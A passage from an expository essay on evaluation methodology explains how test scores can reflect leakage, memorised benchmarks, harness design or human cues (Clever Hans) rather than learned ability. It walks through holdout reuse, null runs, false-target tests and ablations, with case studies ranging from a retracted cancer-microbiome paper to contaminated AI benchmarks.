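The "once" matters because test scores also depend partly on luck. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, its score will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. A researcher who tries 100 equally good models on that test and keeps the best can expect it to score about 83.2% if the models' errors are independent, and less if they make similar mistakes. With 10,000 questions, the best of the 100 would score about 81%.

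Held-out data can't be used to train the model, and small fields may have too few examples to spare. It is also hard to use the held-out set only once. A team that gets a disappointing test score has every reason to fix the model and try again, but once it changes the model in response to that score, the set has become another validation set. The team then needs new data for a clean second test.

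A single clean test can't reveal a fault that affects all the data. The classifier that learned the direction of the light in biopsy images would have passed a test on more slides from the same two batches. A researcher can also choose which held-out set to report, or test several projects and publish only the one that succeeded. If other teams have used the same public test for years, she may have started from a design they chose because it scored well on that test.

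### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced Thresholdout, a procedure that keeps held-out data reliable through more uses, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The researcher has full access to the training data but never sees the held-out set. She sends questions to a program that has access to it, and she can ask only for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy.

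The program works like this:

1. It calculates the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
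5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.04, the budget is 20, and the comparison has no noise. A first model scores 0.84 in training and 0.83 on the held-out data. The program returns 0.84, which the researcher already knew. A second model scores 0.91 in training and 0.82 on the held-out data, because it has memorised quirks of the training data. The program might return 0.824, which leaves 19 such answers in the budget.

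In the first case, the researcher learns only that her model hasn't badly overfitted. In the second, she gets a warning, but the noise keeps her from learning much about any one held-out example. The method uses *differential privacy*, a guarantee that replacing one example would hardly change the probability of any answer. This makes it hard to tune a model to chance patterns in the held-out set, even if she bases each new question on earlier answers.

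The held-out set this requires grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, so a researcher can ask many questions that cause no alarm. The required size grows faster with the number of alarms, so a team that overfits constantly will reach its limit on alarms and need new data.

The procedure is also too coarse to rank many models that perform similarly. With a threshold of 0.04, an answer can be wrong by roughly four percentage points, so it can't establish which of two models is better if they differ by one point. Lowering the threshold makes answers more precise but requires much more held-out data. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

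The guarantee also assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the population the researcher wants to learn about. Thresholdout can't detect a bad sensor that affected both the training and held-out data. It also can't stop her from checking the accuracy of 50 models and publishing the one that matched her theory, since every accuracy it reported could be correct.

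## Checking for answers in the data and help from people or software

Thresholdout guards against a researcher tuning her model to the held-out data, but a system can also get the answer in other ways. The person running the test may reveal it, the training data may already contain it, or the software around the model may supply part of it. The system's output is correct in these cases, but it is a mistake to credit that output to the system's own learning.

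### The horse that seemed to calculate

In 1904 a Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse, Clever Hans, that appeared to read, do arithmetic and know the calendar, answering mostly by tapping a hoof. Von Osten charged no admission, and a commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, found no tricks. Hans also answered correctly when other people asked the questions, which made fraud by von Osten unlikely.

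In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst describes varying whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, he showed the horse number cards that no one present could see, and at other times cards the questioner had seen. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. They then repeated each sum with the total known.

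| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst mixed tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which he didn't, so the difference in results can't be due to Hans being tired or stubborn. In one series, Hans tapped 14 times for an 8 that von Osten hadn't seen, then 8 times once von Osten knew the number.

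A horse that could read would also have done well in public, so his successes there had a likelihood ratio of about 1. If a horse that can read gets 98% of cards right whoever is asking, a correct answer to a card the questioner hasn't seen has a ratio of 0.98/0.08, or about 12. Years of exhibitions therefore provided less evidence than a few dozen tests.

Pfungst next fitted the horse, Hans, with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time in the 56 tests where he could see the questioner and 6% of the time in the 35 where he couldn't. In another 11 tests, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He wore the blinders in every test, so discomfort wasn't the reason he failed when the questioner was out of view.

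Smaller blinders had given a less clear result. Hans got 24% right in 25 tests where he couldn't see the questioner, and 72% right in 39 where it was doubtful whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen, which gives about 34 correct answers out of 64, or 53%, and would suggest that the horse didn't need to see anyone.

The cue turned out to be a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. They did this involuntarily and without knowing it.

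Von Osten believed that Hans could hear him silently thinking the question. He tested this by blocking the sound, for instance with lined ear-muffs. Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong with the sound supposedly blocked and all 28 right otherwise, as von Osten had predicted. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly even with the sound blocked. In von Osten's failed tests, Hans always tapped too many times, as would happen if von Osten expected failure and didn't give the signal to stop. So an experimenter's expectations can produce convincing but misleading results even in a control experiment.

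Help can come from someone other than the questioner. When Pfungst asked the horse Hans for the weekdays of various dates, Hans got 4 of 14 right, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, knew the answers to those four. Likewise, anyone who rewords a computer program's prompt after a bad answer, or decides when the program has finished, shouldn't know the right answer.

### Leakage and its types

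Unlike Hans, a program can pick up the answers in advance from its training data, which is a form of leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan divided leakage into eight types, which fall into three groups.

- The researcher fails to separate the training and test data. There may be no test set at all, or the same examples may appear in both sets. She may also process the two sets together, or use both to decide which variables to include.
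- The model uses an input that it shouldn't have. A program that predicts high blood pressure from a list of the patient's medicines can simply look for blood-pressure drugs.
- The test set differs from the cases that the claim is about. The model may train on events that happened after the ones it has to predict, or the training and test examples may be related to each other. The researcher may also have tested it on an unrepresentative group.

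Related examples are easy to overlook. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford at first randomly assigned 80% of about 112,000 chest X-rays to the training set, although the images came from only about 31,000 patients. If a patient has four images and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. A program could then do well partly by recognising the patient. Putting all of a patient's images on the same side of the split prevents this.

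Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They compiled the list from other researchers' reviews, so it shows where people have looked for leakage and can't be used to estimate the overall rate. They also reran studies that had used complex machine learning to predict civil wars. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

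### The cancer microbes that marked their own samples

In the 2020 *Nature* paper *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues searched 18,116 samples from a public cancer collection for genetic material from microbes. The samples covered 33 types of cancer, and a machine-learning program could distinguish many of them using only the microbial data, often with near-perfect accuracy. This raised hopes of diagnosing cancer from a blood sample.

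Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023). They found two errors and considered either one enough to invalidate the original findings. The first was that most of the genetic sequences labelled as bacterial were human. Published bacterial genomes sometimes contain stretches of human DNA by mistake, so human fragments from a tumour can match them.

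The second error is the clearer case of leakage. Laboratories differ in how they collect and sequence samples, and Poore and colleagues had processed the counts to correct for this. The processing gave each cancer type a distinctive pattern of values, even for microbes that the sequencing hadn't detected.

A standard formula for the first step of such processing shows how a zero can become informative. If a microbe has r reads (detected fragments) in a sample with R reads in total, the processed value is

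log₂[ (r + 0.5) / (R + 1) × 1,000,000 ]

The 0.5 is there because zero has no logarithm. Suppose one laboratory handled all the samples of cancer A and counted about 1 million reads in each, while another handled all the samples of cancer B and counted about 4 million in each. A microbe absent from every sample then gets a value of log₂(0.5) = −1 in cancer A and log₂(0.125) = −3 in cancer B. A program can separate the two cancers perfectly by checking whether the value is above −2. Later steps that adjust for the laboratory can add to the problem, because the laboratory largely predicts the cancer.

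One example in the reanalysis was *Hepandensovirus*, a group of shrimp viruses. Almost no sample contained any reads from it, but after processing, its values set one adrenal cancer apart from the other cancers, and the program relied on them heavily.

Testing on held-out samples didn't reveal the error because the researchers had processed all the samples together before dividing them, so the test samples carried the same marks as the training samples. Rescaling a whole data set before setting the test cases aside is the same mistake, but the effect here was much larger. The researchers would have found the error quickly by looking up the raw counts for the microbes the program relied on most.

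Poore, Knight and colleagues defended their conclusions, reporting that they could still distinguish cancers after removing more of the human sequences, and also without the disputed processing. *Nature* retracted the article in June 2024, after further review found that the errors affected some of its findings and that the evidence no longer supported the conclusions drawn from them. By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the same data.

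The retraction doesn't prove that tumours contain no characteristic microbes. But the defence is also incomplete, because even raw counts can reveal which laboratory handled a sample. Traces of bacteria get into samples from equipment and chemicals, and they vary between laboratories. A convincing test would need each laboratory to handle several types of cancer, so that recognising the laboratory wouldn't help identify the cancer.

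### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

Outsiders cannot inspect most language models' training data, so leakage is harder to establish. A 2025 dispute shows how researchers can find it indirectly.

Many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times, a program rewards the attempts whose final answers are correct, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues replaced the checker with random rewards, so that right and wrong answers were equally likely to be rewarded. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

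The model's score rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 24.1 points when only wrong answers were rewarded, and 21.4 points with random rewards. The random version is a null run, meaning the same procedure with the answer removed, and it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A 20-point gain from a new training method on this model would therefore have been little reason to credit the method. The same treatment did little for models from other families, such as Meta's Llama.

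Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues noticed that this model often reasons by writing computer code, which it can't run, and that its answers are more accurate when they contain code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code from about 65% to over 90%.

They traced the effect to a safety limit in the training method, which stops the probability of any piece of text from changing too much at once. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase. A piece of text with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. For one with probability 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on unlikely text, so the model drifts toward text it was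 already likely to produce. When they removed the limit, the gain from random rewards disappeared.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, offered a simpler explanation for the high scores. They gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions. A Llama model's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen's exact completion rate fell to zero. The most likely explanation is that MATH-500 was in its training data.

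Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that couldn't have been on the internet. On these, correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random and wrong rewards didn't. This supports their explanation, but arithmetic also needs a different kind of reasoning from competition mathematics, so familiarity with the questions may not be the only reason the results differed.

Others have questioned parts of both accounts. Nikhil Chandak and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, had reported lower starting scores than the models achieve with suitable prompts and settings. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the models learning to format answers as the checker expected. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2025) disputes that the safety limit provides a useful signal and argues that random rewards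 can help even when the test questions haven't leaked.

These explanations can all be partly right. A model could have memorised some answers and also score better once it settles on one way of working. Under any of them, someone judging a new training method should run it with random rewards, on more than one family of models, before concluding that it teaches a model anything.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

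Leaked questions do more damage when the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems in which a model writes a fix and hidden tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

The audit found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems and solutions. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct repairs. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions.

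Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set. A programmer who repaired everything correctly but never guessed such details would score only 83.6%. A model that remembered the original repair would know the details and could score higher. Above a certain point, then, a better score may reflect memory more than skill.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to examine, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. OpenAI also competes on coding benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people use. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

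### Two scores for the same model

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games, and neither involves a leaked answer. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

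The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ in what they carry over between requests. A language model keeps nothing from earlier requests unless the harness sends it back, and a game can take hundreds of moves. With the Standard harness, Astra can keep notes it writes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and shortens the record when it gets too long (compaction). OpenAI designed both features for its own models.

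| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The setting for how much the model reasons makes a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. In games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. This suggests that with the Standard harness the model spends much of its effort working out again what it had already understood. The comparison enables both features together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

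ARC Prize explains that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and part of the test is deciding what is worth writing down. The adapter measures how well a model plays with the memory its developer built for it.

The adapter preserves only the model's own earlier work and contains no information about the games, so the higher score isn't cheating. A harness that contained a game's rules or a list of common goals would have supplied the model with knowledge. People who play the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so in that respect the adapter arguably makes the model's test closer to the human one. However, outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning, so they have to trust that the adapter does only what its description says.

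The 99.9% should not be compared with scores from the other harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web admits making the same comparison in its own coverage. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

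The earlier model would have gained from the adapter's features too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. If the 7.8% also tripled, it would rise to about 23%.

OpenAI says it investigated because Sol's low scores were puzzling. A company is less likely to look for faults in a harness that gives its model a high score, and the same one-sided checking lets a researcher steer an exponent toward 1.5. OpenAI's suspicion seems to have been right in this case, since ARC Prize found a large gain for Astra at every effort level in its own runs. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with labels, which is better than letting each company choose, as Meta did with its versions of Llama 4.

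A harness can also give a model new tools. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game, it built one program to find routes and another to predict how guards would move. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

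### Anthropic's enzyme system

An outsider can at least switch off a harness, but in scientific discovery, help can come from earlier researchers whose work the system may or may not have seen.

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an unusual set of molecules in viruses. According to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic's scientists gave only high-level direction. The work was on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. CRISPR, the basis of a well-known gene-editing method, also began as a puzzling pattern of repeated DNA.

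The scientists instructed about 950 AI agents, copies of Claude that can plan and carry out tasks, to search a huge collection of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of these enzymes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the search took 21 hours. The agents picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent then noticed a series of repeats beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

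The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that, according to Anthropic, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein as parts of a larger system. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He said they had recognised the repeats more than a year earlier but hadn't published, and that they had told Claude about them. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre says he shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system with Claude while using it for his research. The New York Times, where the article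 first appeared, reviewed messages and other materials that seem to confirm this.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre says he can't be sure that his work played any part. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

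#### What the overlap can show

Mestre told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). This strongly suggests that they found the same thing, but it is weak evidence that one finding led to the other. The viruses' DNA is in public databases, and anyone who finds the system there will find those genes, so the match is about as likely under independent discovery as under copying (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

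To check that the viruses produce the RNA, Claude retrieved data from a 2022 experiment on infected microbes. This is a more telling overlap, because Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year earlier and shared the results with Claude. How much it matters depends on how many suitable experiments exist. Choosing the same one out of fifty would be quite a coincidence, but any competent researcher would have used it if it was the only one. Mestre accepts that the overlap may be a coincidence, since people in the field do similar work.

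Shared mistakes or arbitrary choices, such as the same wrong boundary for a gene, would be better evidence of copying. So far, the public accounts include no examples. It would also help to repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre began using Claude.

A patent application is another possible source besides Mestre's unpublished work. A company he consulted for filed it in 2023, and it covered a number of reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so the enzymes may have reached the training data without anyone misusing a private conversation. The Irish Times also quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, who told The New York Times that many researchers already knew about these systems.

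#### What the scientists supplied

Whether Claude made the discovery on its own also depends on what Anthropic's scientists gave it. They chose the type of enzyme and the databases and provided five examples of reverse transcriptases. The Irish Times reports that the agents then wrote their own software to search for similar genes. Mestre gives the scientists more of the credit. He told Anadolu, in remarks carried by Sabah, that the task was quite narrow and that experts had computed the data set in advance, so the model was working within limits they had already set.

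This resembles the dispute over BACON, whose designers had picked the two columns of data related by Kepler's law. But Claude had far more left to find than BACON did. Even if biologists had decided where to look, Claude did a substantial part of the work by choosing among thousands of candidates and noticing a pattern beside one of them. Anthropic hasn't published the exact prompts, so readers can't tell how much the instructions narrowed the search.

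Anthropic's claim that the agents found the repeats in the databases is probably true, since nobody has disputed that the repeats are there or that the search took place. If Mestre's account is right, the claim to be first holds only for published work. The claim that Claude found the system autonomously is the hardest to judge, because the relevant records are private.

### Why it is hard to credit a model with a discovery

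In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that this difficulty is general. The same output is evidence of reasoning if nothing like it was in the training data, and of plagiarism if the model reproduced someone's work without credit. Outsiders usually can't search the training data. Even if they could, they might miss earlier work that is in another language or uses different terms.

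He adds that a model can mislead people without claiming credit. A user asks a model whether a result is new, and the model replies that its search didn't find it. The user then announces the result as a discovery. Each step may be honest, but the original source goes uncredited.

Mossel proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system should publish the code used to train the model, its training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full record of prompts and replies. This record would show how much of the answer people supplied. It should include earlier conversations if the model kept summaries of them. He also wants researchers to disclose failed attempts.

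In his view, claims that language models reason currently fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test that a scientific claim must be refutable. This goes too far, because secrecy makes a claim harder to refute but not impossible. Finding a close match for a supposed discovery in an old journal would count heavily against it, even if the company never released its data. Wu and colleagues also found good evidence that a model had memorised questions, without access to its training data, when they gave it the first part of each one. Still, the added difficulty of refuting a claim is a good reason to give it less credit.

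Some of Mossel's examples also raise separate problems. He cites AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind program that found new ways to multiply matrices, and notes that other researchers later obtained some of the same results with standard search methods. This suggests that the problem was easier than it had seemed, but it isn't evidence that AlphaTensor copied anything. He also cites GNoME, a system credited with discovering 2.2 million crystal structures. Chemists objected that many of the structures were unstable or trivial variations on known materials, but this objection concerns the value of the output rather than its source.

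Most companies also won't agree to publish all four items. Mossel names IBM's Granite as an exception, with its data, training procedure and model all public. The record of prompts is the easiest item to provide, and it would settle some questions about Claude's enzyme search without revealing any training data. The record couldn't rule out that the model had learned about the system beforehand.

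## Tests for supplied knowledge in a finished system

Most companies won't publish the records that Mossel asks for, so outsiders usually have to judge a system by how it behaves. They can change one thing and test it again, as Pfungst did when he varied whether the questioner knew the answer. The tests range from ones that need only the original software and some extra computing time to one that requires training a new model from scratch.

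### Null runs

A null run repeats the procedure on noise or on data with shuffled labels. If the expected answer still appears, the procedure can produce it without evidence from the data. Suppose an ordinary fit to the shuffled readings in the exponent example returns an exponent of 0. The fit with the added term returns (0 + 13.5)/10 = 1.35.

When the output is a score, one null run isn't enough, because shuffled labels sometimes give a good score by luck. Suppose a classifier gets 71% of its test cases right. The tester shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure B times, and counts the k null runs that score 71% or more. The p-value, which is the probability of a score at least this high when the labels mean nothing, is

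p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With B = 999 and k = 4, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

The ones in the formula count the real run. If the labels mean nothing, their real order is one more random order, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. Many programs leave out the ones and report k/B, which is zero when no null run reaches the real score. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), by Phipson and Smyth, most published p-values of this kind are too low by about 1/B. The error is small for a single test but serious for many. A researcher who tests 20,000 genes may multiply each p-value by 20,000 to correct for the number of tests. A p-value of 0 stays at 0, whereas the correct value of 0.001 becomes 20, so the result no longer counts as a finding.

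*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, one of which is that the shuffles all produce different arrangements and never the original one. With many examples, an occasional repeat hardly matters. Shuffling the wrong units is a worse mistake. If each patient has four X-rays with the same diagnosis, shuffling the labels image by image can give one patient's X-rays different diagnoses, which never happens in the real data. The null scores may then be too low, which makes the real score look better than it is. The tester should move each patient's labels as a block.

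In the best-known null run, in 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and applied a standard analysis of the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from research on the inner workings of neural networks. In its own demonstration, a language network with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier could still predict from the network's internal values, with some success, whether a sentence was positive or negative. The classifier learned from information about the words, which passed through the network even though it was untrained.

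It also matters whether the tester shuffles before or after training. Some neuroscientists train a decoder to reconstruct features of speech from a listener's brain recordings. They can shift the finished reconstruction against the real sound and see whether the match disappears, or they can train decoders on misaligned recordings and test them on aligned ones. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) recommends the first method for deciding whether the brain follows the sound, because the second method's result also depends on how well the training worked. Someone looking for supplied knowledge needs the second method, because it shows what the decoder would have produced without learning anything real.

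A null run can succeed even when the designer didn't put the answer in. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes giving random rewards to a version of the language model OLMo-2 while it worked on "problems" made of random tokens. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, though a typical run probably gained less. The outcome was very different when the prompts contained only random tokens. The instruction seems to have brought out an ability the model already had, so the tester had removed only one of the sources of the answer.

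If the null runs don't produce the answer, the procedure probably doesn't create it from nothing, but it may still exaggerate a weak signal. The test also covers only the steps that the tester repeats. If a researcher threw out readings by hand, she would have to do the same, by the same standard, for each of the 999 shuffled sets, which nobody is likely to do.

### A false target

The tester can also leave the data alone and steer toward a wrong answer with the same force. In the exponent example, the data favour 1.2, and steering toward 1.5 yields 1.47. Aiming at 2.0 instead changes the objective to (b − 1.2)² + 9(b − 2.0)², which has its minimum at

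b = (1.2 + 9 × 2.0) / 10 = 1.92

The target moved by 0.5 and the output moved by 0.45, so the target accounts for 90% of the answer. If the target had no influence, the output would not have moved. Anyone who can change the target can calculate this share and use it to recover 1.2, the value the data alone would give, without knowing the weight in the objective.

The designer could correctly say that her answer fits the data better than the false one. The squared distance from the best-fitting exponent, 1.2, is 0.073 for 1.47 and 0.518 for 1.92, about seven times as much. But comparing only the two steered outputs would not reveal that 1.2 fits better than both.

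An output that does not follow the target can be just as revealing. The Qwen model's score on MATH-500 rose even though only wrong answers earned rewards. On the newly generated arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. There the model followed the rewards, as it should if the training teaches it something. Following a target is a fault only when the designer presents the output as independent of it.

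Steering equally hard toward the false target is easy when the steering comes from a number in a formula. It is hard when the steering comes from a person's judgment, because a researcher can't make herself expect 2.0 as sincerely as she expected 1.5. A second analyst could do the work after being told that the answer should be 2.0, but this means misleading him until he finishes. The system must also be able to reach the false target. If the software allows exponents only up to 1.6, it can't return 1.92, and its failure to do so is no evidence that the original answer came from the data.

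### Removing the prior

Engineers often have good reasons to supply part of a formula, and would like to know how much difference it made. Rodriguez (2026), in *Shared Symbolic Backbones for Physically Consistent Multi-Output Symbolic Regression*, describes a protocol for this, published in July 2026. The program searches for equations by altering and recombining formulas, and the designer runs it in three ways:

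- With no prior, the search starts from random formulas.
- With an offered prior, the designer puts the expected piece among the starting formulas, and the search can keep or discard it.
- With a forced prior, the designer freezes the piece and the program fits only its constants.

| No prior | Offered | Forced | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the form | Keeps it | Fits | The data are enough, and the prior was unnecessary |
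| Misses it | Keeps it | Fits | The data support the form, but the search needed a hint |
| Misses it | Drops it | Fits | The data can't establish the form, and the designer imposed it |
| Finds another form | May settle on yet another | Fits about equally well | The prior conflicts with what the data suggest |

Rodriguez calls success that occurs only with a forced prior "nearly uninformative", because it shows only that the assumed form can fit. In the exponent example, a search with no prior returns 1.2, as does a search that starts at 1.5 and can move freely. Only a search with the exponent fixed at 1.5 returns 1.5, and someone who saw only that result could mistake the assumed value for a finding.

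Rodriguez tested the protocol on simulated chemical reactions with known equations. For a standard scheme in which one substance turns into several others, five of six searches without a prior found the right equations, so the prior was unnecessary. A harder case involved reactions on a catalyst, whose rates all contain the factor 1/(1 + u), where u depends on the concentrations. When u is small, this factor is almost the same as e^(−u) (0.909 and 0.905 at u = 0.1), so a search can easily settle on the wrong one. The two differ more at larger u (0.333 and 0.135 at u = 2).

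Even with data from high concentrations, the search with no prior missed the right form, and its error on a standardised scale was 0.13. The error fell to 0.0000069 with the offered prior and to 0.0000022 with the forced one. Rodriguez concludes that the data confirmed the supplied physics. The fall in error is good evidence that this form fits the data better than the one the search found by itself. It is weaker evidence against other formulas, because the offered prior included both the factor and the parts of the equation around it, and the search had already done poorly at finding alternatives. Offering an equally detailed but wrong formula would be a useful further test.

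One run of each kind can also give the wrong pattern by chance. On the catalyst problem, only 25% of repeated runs with an offered prior and 35% with a forced one recovered the equation cleanly. "No prior" is a matter of degree, because someone has to choose which operations the search can use. In another of Rodriguez's benchmarks, the answer contained a sine wave. A search with seven operations rarely found it, but a search with only three, including the sine, found it in 5 of 16 runs.

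### Replacing the learned part

Many systems combine a learned model with a search, so their success may not be due to the learned model. To check, the tester replaces the learned model with something simple and keeps everything else the same. In *Separating Learning from Search and Feedback in Budgeted Inverse Design* (November 2026), Yang and Wang reported such a comparison for the design of materials made of a small repeating cell.

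The task was to find a cell whose conductivity and two measures of stiffness were all within 2% of their targets. The search could choose among 80 types of cell, adjust their dimensions, and simulate up to 30 designs. It chose designs from a table of predicted properties, which was filled in by three neural networks in the learned version and by simple interpolation between stored designs in the unlearned version. Both versions used the results of each simulation to correct the table before choosing the next design.

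Yang and Wang fixed their analysis plan before generating 200 new targets. They ran the learned search ten times per target because its networks start from random settings. It succeeded in 1,687 of 2,000 runs (84.35%). The unlearned search always gives the same result for a given target, so they counted it once per target. It succeeded on 167 of 200 (83.5%), which is 0.85 percentage points lower.

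To find out how much this difference depended on the particular targets, they drew 200 targets at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. They did this 20,000 times, keeping the numbers of each main kind of cell the same. The middle 95% of the results ran from −2.7 to +4.5 points. They resampled targets rather than individual runs because ten runs on an easy target will mostly succeed together, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

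Zero is inside the interval, so the study detected no gain from learning. That doesn't prove learning was useless, since the results are compatible with a gain of 4 points or a loss of 2, though not with a gain of 10. For the hardest cells, which blend two shapes, the interval was wider, from −4.4 to +9.3.

A comparison like this can also show no difference because the part under test doesn't matter to the system. Yang and Wang ruled this out by trying a much worse table and a much better one.

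| Source of the table | Success on the 200 targets |
|---|---|
| One crude fit for each main kind of cell | 36.0% |
| Interpolation between stored designs | 83.5% |
| Neural networks | 84.4% |
| Extra simulations of each type of cell | 96.5% |

So the quality of the table matters a great deal, but the networks didn't improve it enough to produce a detectable gain. They predicted the properties of blended cells with a typical error of about 18%, compared with 25% for interpolation. Both errors are far above the 2% tolerance, which may be why the corrections from simulation mattered more. When the search chose its next designs without those corrections, success fell to 66.5% with the learned table and 63% with the unlearned one.

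An earlier comparison on 72 targets had favoured learning by 6.0 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 11.6. Yang and Wang had already selected the learned version partly because its error on a few development targets was at least 10% lower than the unlearned version's, which may have biased the comparison in its favour. They also chose to pool the 72 targets after seeing the data. If they had stopped there, they could have published a gain that their larger test didn't reproduce.

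The result covers one library and a coarse simulator, and every type of cell had stored examples to interpolate between. Learning might help more for types without stored examples. It still gave no detectable gain when the examples for 14 types of blended cell were removed, but only 22 targets had originally come from those types, and a gain of up to 18 points on them remains possible. In general, the result of this test depends on the quality of the replacement. A badly tuned replacement makes the learned part look valuable, while one that contains a lot of expert knowledge can make it look worthless. For example, a fixed sequence of Li and colleagues' specialised tools did nearly as well as their trained model.

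### Controls for the investigator's own tools

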